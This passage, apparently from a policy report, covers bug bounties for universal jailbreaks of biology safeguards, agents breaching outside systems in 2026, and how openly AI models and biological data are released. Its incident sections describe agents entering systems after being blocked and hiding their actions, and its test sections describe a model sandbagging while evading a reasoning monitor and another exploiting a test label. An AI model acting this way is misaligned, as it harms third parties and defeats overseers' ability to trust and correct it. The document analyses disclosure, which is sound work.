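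The paper gives two examples. In the first, a company finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and works with the government to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar two years later with Project Glasswing, though it chose the defenders itself. In the second, someone improves a free biological design tool enough to give real help in designing pathogens, and the government can only follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures. Defenses take longer to develop in biology than in software, so a few months' warning is far more useful in the first case.

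Many experts interviewed for the paper thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or report nothing because they doubted the law would protect them. The paper also notes that people have reasons to stay silent and that responsibility for newer risks, such as models that deceive their developers, is unclear. It assumes that good tests for these capabilities exist or soon will, and the reporting process depends on the quality of those tests.

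Governments that receive early warning of a hacking capability also have a conflict of interest, because they can use it to attack as well as defend, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Sending reports to agencies whose main job is defence would reduce this problem but not remove it, because agencies of the same government share information.

### Bounties for biological safeguards

OpenAI pays outsiders to look for weaknesses in the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The programme began in July 2025 with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which asked researchers with experience in security, AI red-teaming, or chemical and biological risk to find a universal jailbreak. This is a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question in a fixed set.

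| Opened | Model | Questions | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | A set challenge | $50,000 |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts instead of one. It can make smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

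In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned these contests into a permanent private programme. It invites some experts directly, and others apply with their name, affiliation and experience. Everyone accepted signs a confidentiality agreement. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, this agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The announcement doubles the reward but does not mention whether anyone won the earlier one.

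Anthropic was more open about a public contest in February 2025. It reported that four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and that it paid the winners $55,000 in total. It could publish these figures without helping anyone repeat the attack.

Vetting the entrants and keeping the prompts secret are sensible precautions. A working prompt is the kind of ready-made tool that Shevlane and Dafoe thought most useful to unskilled attackers. Secrecy about the findings is harder to justify. If OpenAI left a known weakness unfixed, the person who found it could not say so. They also could not warn another company whose model had the same weakness unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI could keep the prompts confidential and still publish how many people took part, how many succeeded and how long each fix took.

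### Three incidents and their dates

Unlike flaw reports, which describe what might happen, incident reports describe what has happened. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to disclose that their models had broken into other people's computers. This put the companies in an unfamiliar position, because they had caused the damage and also held the best evidence of it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models taking part in hacking exercises breached three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after identifying the system as real. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real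 systems.

The third incident involved an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending found a way into the site after being blocked. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the case using almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament in November.

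| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself; OpenAI contacted it about the link on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 24 July | 27 July for the two organisations it could reach | 30 July |
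| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date of the breach in American time.

Anthropic told the organisations it could reach within three days of finding the breaches, and told the public three days later. OpenAI was even faster to tell Hugging Face once it realised it was connected to the attack, but Hugging Face had by then been dealing with an unknown attacker for days. An OpenAI monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, but staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

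Publication had one clear benefit, because without OpenAI's announcement three breaches might have stayed undiscovered for much longer. Anthropic began searching its records two days after the announcement, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three breaches by the next day. Neither of the two organisations it first reached had noticed anything.

### An intrusion reported as a tip

OpenAI handled the Medicare case much worse. Its security team found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs and had recorded it by 12 August. The company then waited 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

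When OpenAI did write, it emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where the public can report flaws. OpenAI explained that a model had read some of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file, and that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. This is how an independent researcher would report a flaw. A researcher who has only noticed a weakness can reasonably spend a month checking it before reporting it. But if someone has already entered a system, its owner needs to know immediately to find out what else the intruder did.

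The Australian side was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute were not told until 19 September. Meanwhile, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, which would have been an open-ended embargo.

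Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York. He also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its response and for what its models had done. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted mishandling the case, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

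### What outside investigators could see

Hugging Face and the Australian agency could check the companies' accounts against their own logs, but other outsiders depended largely on what the developers chose to show them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the incident's events from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis was more than twice as long as OpenAI's own report. But the period they studied began after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so they were not asked to judge the decisions that let the tests continue.

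Anthropic discussed with METR a wider review that would include all the transcripts and some access to the models. It promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations involved. That is a good reason to withhold the transcripts from the public, but not from an investigator who has agreed to confidentiality.

In another case, outsiders needed no permission to investigate. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised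 rules for reporting such behaviour. The researchers could do this only because a wiki keeps a public record of its changes, whereas outsiders have no access to records of most of what an agent does inside a company's own network.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. In one case, models concealed their mistakes. Any employee can flag an incident, and investigators then decide whether to make it public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex ones.

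OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc" and said it would now publish even before it had fully explained or corrected a behaviour, according to a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. This reverses the usual order in software, where the fix comes first. The change is reasonable for many of these cases. For example, knowing that a model sometimes hides its mistakes helps attackers little but lets other developers test for the same behaviour.

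The framework is weakest on cases that affect a third party, which go on the track without a timetable. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The lack of a timetable is partly justified, because the victim should hear first and may need time to repair its systems. OpenAI also intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. But when it announced the framework, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least five weeks, and none of the six reports covered it.

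### What the law requires

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who must report and to whom, which incidents count, whether harm must already have occurred, and what happens after a report. Lawmakers have so far paid most attention to the deadline for reporting, and their rules on it differ widely.

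| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Latest date for the Medicare breach, if the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The state | 15 August |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 17 August |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | 27 August |

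The last column counts from 12 August. OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed even the longest of these deadlines by two weeks. Anthropic's public post, six days after it found the breaches, would have met California's deadline but not the other two, though it could have reported privately sooner.

However, these rules probably did not cover the three incidents. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have been hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face case might qualify, since the agents reportedly tried to hide what they were doing, but this is open to dispute. New York's law did not yet apply.

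The EU's code is broader. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed it in full, including a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. This undercuts the company's complaint that no clear standard exists. But the complaint is fair for incidents like the wiki posts, which showed agents doing things nobody had intended but caused no obvious breach or measurable harm. Reports under the code also go to officials, not the public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has filed one.

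None of these deadlines would have got a warning to the Australian agency soon after the breach, because each starts only when the developer learns of the incident or decides that one has occurred. Up to 55 of the 84 days that Tom's Hardware counted had passed before OpenAI noticed. A 72-hour rule that also covered notice to victims would have shortened the wait to about 58 days. Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover its earliest breach. A deadline without a duty to monitor can even reward a company for never reviewing its test records, since the deadline then never starts.

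A better rule for notifying victims would separate the first warning from the full account, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for manufacturers whose products are under attack. OpenAI needed weeks to establish what its agent had done in June, but it could have first sent the Australian agency a one-sentence warning that the agent had been inside the portal.

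## Releasing AI models and biological data

OpenAI could stop the agent that entered the Australian portal because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model gives up that control. In 2019, AI researchers argued at length for the first time about whether to publish models, and both sides took their arguments from software disclosure.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned to write by predicting the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

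The comparison was imperfect because nobody was writing a patch while OpenAI waited. The weakness that people could exploit with GPT-2 was readers' habit of assuming that a person wrote the text. OpenAI used the delay to study how people might misuse the model and to give people time to discuss it. In May it released a larger, 345-million-parameter version and shared the two biggest versions with selected partners. It released the full model in November.

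OpenAI's critics drew on the same literature. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that defenders need to study an attack to stop it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, when his own team published such a model, he accepted the danger but said that, as in security research, it was a reason for openness. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's caution.

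In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost at about $50,000 of computing time and argued that so many people could do the same that withholding the model achieved little. The argument had some merit, but the students had built their copy on Grover's published code, so the Grover team's openness had made OpenAI's restraint less effective, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. By the time of its follow-up report, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

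When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI gave the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release. Staged release makes this argument easy because each version only has to be justified against the one before, so a series of small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

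After nine months, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the delay worked, the model was never very dangerous, or misuse went undetected. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

The cost of training such a model fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73 for a better one in January 2026, according to an estimate quoted in Willison (2026). Developers' main worries have also moved from fake text to hacking and weapons.

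### What a developer can take back

A developer can release a model in several forms, and they differ most in how much control it keeps.

| Form of release | What other people get | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea and the method | Nothing |
| Code | A working recipe, without the trained weights | Its own copy, but not anyone else's |
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the developer's computers | Access for one user or for everyone, but not answers already given |
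| Open weights | The trained model itself | Nothing |

These forms also help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that weights are most useful to those who can't afford to train a model, so publishing them matters more when training is expensive.

Hosted access lets a company watch for misuse and act on it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. It could not have done this if the scientists had run the model on their own machines. Hosting gives incomplete protection, though, because a competitor can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

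A middle course is to give the weights only to approved researchers. Meta tried this with its first Llama model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. A company that shares weights has to trust everyone who holds a copy, but it can let people use a hosted model without giving them the weights.

With open weights, users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further. To assess the risk, a developer therefore has to test the model as an attacker might alter it. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high risk. The test covered the methods OpenAI's staff could think of in 2025, but attackers can keep trying new ones on the same weights for years.

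### Safety levels from the laboratory

Biologists match a laboratory's precautions to the organism inside it. At biosafety level 1, staff handle microbes that don't normally make healthy people ill. At level 4, they wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets to handle viruses such as Ebola. In 2023 Anthropic adapted this idea into AI Safety Levels (ASL), which require stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. At ASL-3, the company adds filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons and tightens security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

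Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone develop a weapon. This uncertainty was enough to require precautions, as under the strong precautionary principle, but the precautions were filters and security controls rather than a ban.

AI developers differ from laboratories in several ways that weaken the comparison. A laboratory usually knows which organism it will handle, while a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it. AI companies also sell access to their models, whereas laboratories keep their organisms contained. Finally, Anthropic writes its own rules and can change them, while the guidance on biosafety levels comes from US health agencies.

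Anthropic has changed its policy on risk thresholds more than once. *Section 2*, a summary of its tests of Mythos Preview, notes that since February 2026 the policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. Anthropic later reworded its threshold for new weapons. The old wording referred to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The new wording requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new threshold is harder to meet.

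OpenAI uses two similar thresholds.

| | Weapons that already exist | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | CB-2: a substitute for world-leading specialists |
| **OpenAI** | High: meaningful help to novices | Critical: help for an expert creating a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the work without people |

Both companies treat their strongest 2026 models as past the first threshold but not the second. For example, Anthropic assumed that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 abilities and applied ASL-3 protections. It was less confident about Mythos 5 in June, when it judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards.

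### The biological findings of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives unusually detailed results. Four tests measure whether the model could help a novice with laboratory work, which OpenAI thinks is one of the main obstacles to making a known weapon. The thresholds are based on human experts' scores.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
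| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that caution isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Counting them as correct rather than wrong decides the result of the third test, where Astra answered the equivalent of 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused 16. Leaving the refusals out would also put Astra above the threshold, with 38 of 44 correct, or 86%. OpenAI therefore treats Astra as past three of the four thresholds and rates it High as a precaution, though it suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative.

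Four harder tests measure whether a model can help design something new. They use harmless or indirect stand-ins, such as predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its activity. Astra reached none of the warning thresholds. On the human protein test it scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30. OpenAI set the thresholds partly by surveying outside experts. It calls them preliminary and expects to revise them.

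Anthropic relies more on trials with people. It had teams of experts work on difficult scientific problems with Mythos 5.2, the model it released in November. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model doesn't reach CB-2 but asks what result would have shown that it did. OpenAI at least gives provisional numbers for such a result, so readers can see how far Astra is from them.

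### What outsiders can check

Neither company publishes everything behind these findings. OpenAI keeps several sets of questions and laboratory measurements private. This is sensible because a model trained on the answers would score too high, and some of the material could be hazardous. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a longer assessment, in August with redactions. Readers can follow the reasoning in such documents but can't repeat the tests.

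OpenAI found a flaw in one of its own tests that shows why this matters. The model had to pick the protein that would bind to a target from five candidates, without being told how many would work. Some versions of the model inferred that only one would, because a label in the test's software contained the words "single_true". OpenAI's staff discovered this by reading transcripts. Astra scored 0% on the same test, although picking one candidate at random would be right a fifth of the time. The score may therefore be a poor measure of its knowledge of biology, but an outsider who saw only the 0% might have found it reassuring.

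Low scores could also be deliberate. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a program that monitored its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nobody has shown that Astra held back in the biology tests, but OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that did.

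Outside testers can fill part of the gap if the company gives them enough access. The nonprofit SecureBio tested both OpenAI models before release with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and also received versions trained not to refuse. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, close to OpenAI's figure. For the earlier model, OpenAI offered advice but SecureBio chose its own methods, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

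SecureBio also reported that, after the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of harmless biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A company would have little reason to advertise this result.

Anthropic did not disclose any outside assessment of the biological and chemical findings for Mythos 5.1, its September model. It named the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

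Even good tests of a model don't show whether its safeguards are switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been off for 11 months of exchanges with the company's contractors. The public knows this because Anthropic disclosed it. An auditor with access to the company's systems might have found the gap much sooner.

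### Models that learn from DNA

Chatbots learn about biology mostly from text, but other models learn directly from biological sequences and can predict or propose new ones. The nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released one such model, Evo 2, in February 2025. It was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, and anyone can download its weights, code and training data. In September 2025 researchers used models from the Evo family to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs produced working viruses.

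Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, then checked that the model performed poorly on them. This safeguard remains when someone downloads the weights, unlike a filter on a chatbot's answers. But it also makes the model less useful for designing vaccines against human viruses.

Excluding data is a weaker safeguard if a user can put the missing knowledge back. In 2025 James Black, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues trained a version of Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen. On a test involving a virus left out of this training, it scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This falls far short of designing a dangerous virus, but it shows that excluding data delays a skilled user more than it stops one. A second group that tested Evo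 2 the same year also found that some of the lost ability came back quickly.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues got more encouraging results when they removed text about biological threats from a language model's training data. The model still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, though it could use dangerous information supplied in a question. The results may differ because a DNA model has already learned general rules about genes that also apply to viruses, while the language model had to learn the missing subject almost from scratch.

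Since the 2026 US policy exempts purely computational work, the decision to leave out data usually rests with each developer.

### Grading data and checking users

Some researchers want to control the data instead of relying on every developer's judgement. Doni Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2026 that scientists sort biological data into five levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to data most likely to give an AI model dangerous abilities, such as measurements that link changes in a virus to how well it spreads.

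Grading can't do much about genomes that are already public, including those Black's group used. It could be more useful for new measurements, which take laboratories and money to produce. A researcher with only a virus's sequence lacks the experimental results that would teach a model which changes matter. The tiers IBBIS runs for the Paraphrase Project data show that such a system can work for one study. Running it for thousands of laboratories would take many more reviewers and an agreed way to handle appeals.

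The other option is to restrict access to the model itself. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale used both approaches with its protein model ESM3. It published a small version trained without data on viruses and certain toxins, and offered the largest version only through its own servers.

Few developers do anything like this. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 cited a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Many of these tools come from university groups. These groups may have no staff to check users, and their members' careers depend on other people using their work. Many of the tools also pose little danger, so the 3% figure overstates the problem. But the same report found that about 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open.

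Restrictions on hosted chatbots also affect ordinary scientists. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests in August to avoid obstructing harmless work, though virology and toxicology stayed off limits. When its successor, Fable 5.2, blocks a biology question, an older model answers instead. Organisations that need broader access can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program to use Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. This is a typical form of managed access, in which a company decides who is a legitimate biologist.

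### How much time restriction buys

Keeping a model closed protects people only until someone releases an open one that is about as good. Three cases give a rough idea of how long that takes.

| Restricted model | Announced | Comparable model with downloadable weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months |
| AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules | May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months |
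| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 4 months |

These are cases in which someone caught up, so they may understate the usual gap. The last comparison also depends on a single hacking test, and a model that matches another at hacking could still be behind in biology. Broader measurements are consistent with these cases. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average gap of about three months.

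Four months is plenty of time to patch DNA screening software, but far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine. The value of restriction therefore depends on whether the people who can respond learn of the danger when the restriction begins and can finish their work before it ends.

There is often no gap at all for specialised biological tools, because their developers publish the weights on the first day.

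### Restriction against openness

People who favour restriction stress that a mistake with open weights is permanent, because a company that discovers a dangerous ability can block it the same day in a hosted model but not in a published one. Restriction also works best against the least skilled attackers, who can neither train a model nor remove its safeguards, and who are the focus of OpenAI's High threshold.

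The first argument for openness is that outsiders can check a model's safeguards. Black's group could show the limits of Evo 2's safeguard because it could download the model, whereas SecureBio needed OpenAI's cooperation. But an attacker can also download Evo 2 and retrain it. Openness also helps defenders whom a company would not think to invite, such as a small public laboratory in a country where outbreaks begin. Fouchier wanted to send the H5N1 details to such places for the same reason.

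Closed models also concentrate power. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which scientists get their strongest tools. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a laboratory that had built its work on one of them would have had no copy to keep using. Supporters of restriction can reply that outside auditors and a right of appeal would limit this power without releasing the weights, but companies' current arrangements for both are patchy.

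Shevlane and Dafoe concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned that misuse of AI tends to exploit habits and institutions, which are harder to fix than code. The reasoning also applies to a model that helps people make pathogens, because vulnerabilities in the human body are even harder to fix. It applies much less to a model that finds software flaws, since defenders can use the model to fix them. A single rule for all open weights would therefore be wrong for some models. But one general-purpose model can have both abilities, and its developer can't release one without the other.

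### Assuming that the defences will fail

A 2025 paper, *Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety*, proposes that biology adopt an approach from computer security called zero trust. Companies once put strong defenses around their networks and checked little inside them. Many now use zero trust, which assumes that an attacker has already got in. Every user and device has to prove its identity repeatedly, and protection is attached to the data themselves.

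The paper compares lists of known pathogens to a castle wall, and argues that they can't stop an organism nobody has seen before. It recommends tracking biological designs securely, attacking defences to find their weaknesses, and sharing warnings between organisations. With tracking, a DNA company could check where a design came from as well as whether it resembles a known toxin, which might help it screen unfamiliar proteins that current programs can't recognise.

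"Assume breach" works in computing partly because companies can often recover from a breach. They can cut off the intruder, change their passwords and restore their files from a backup. These steps can't recall a contagious virus or downloaded model weights. Tracking also depends on people using tools that keep records, and someone with an open model on a private computer can turn off the record-keeping.

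The approach is more persuasive if the breach means losing control over a model, since open models have often caught up with closed ones within months. Planners who expect this would rely less on any one company's filters and more on later defences that work whichever model an attacker used, such as screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and cleaning indoor air.
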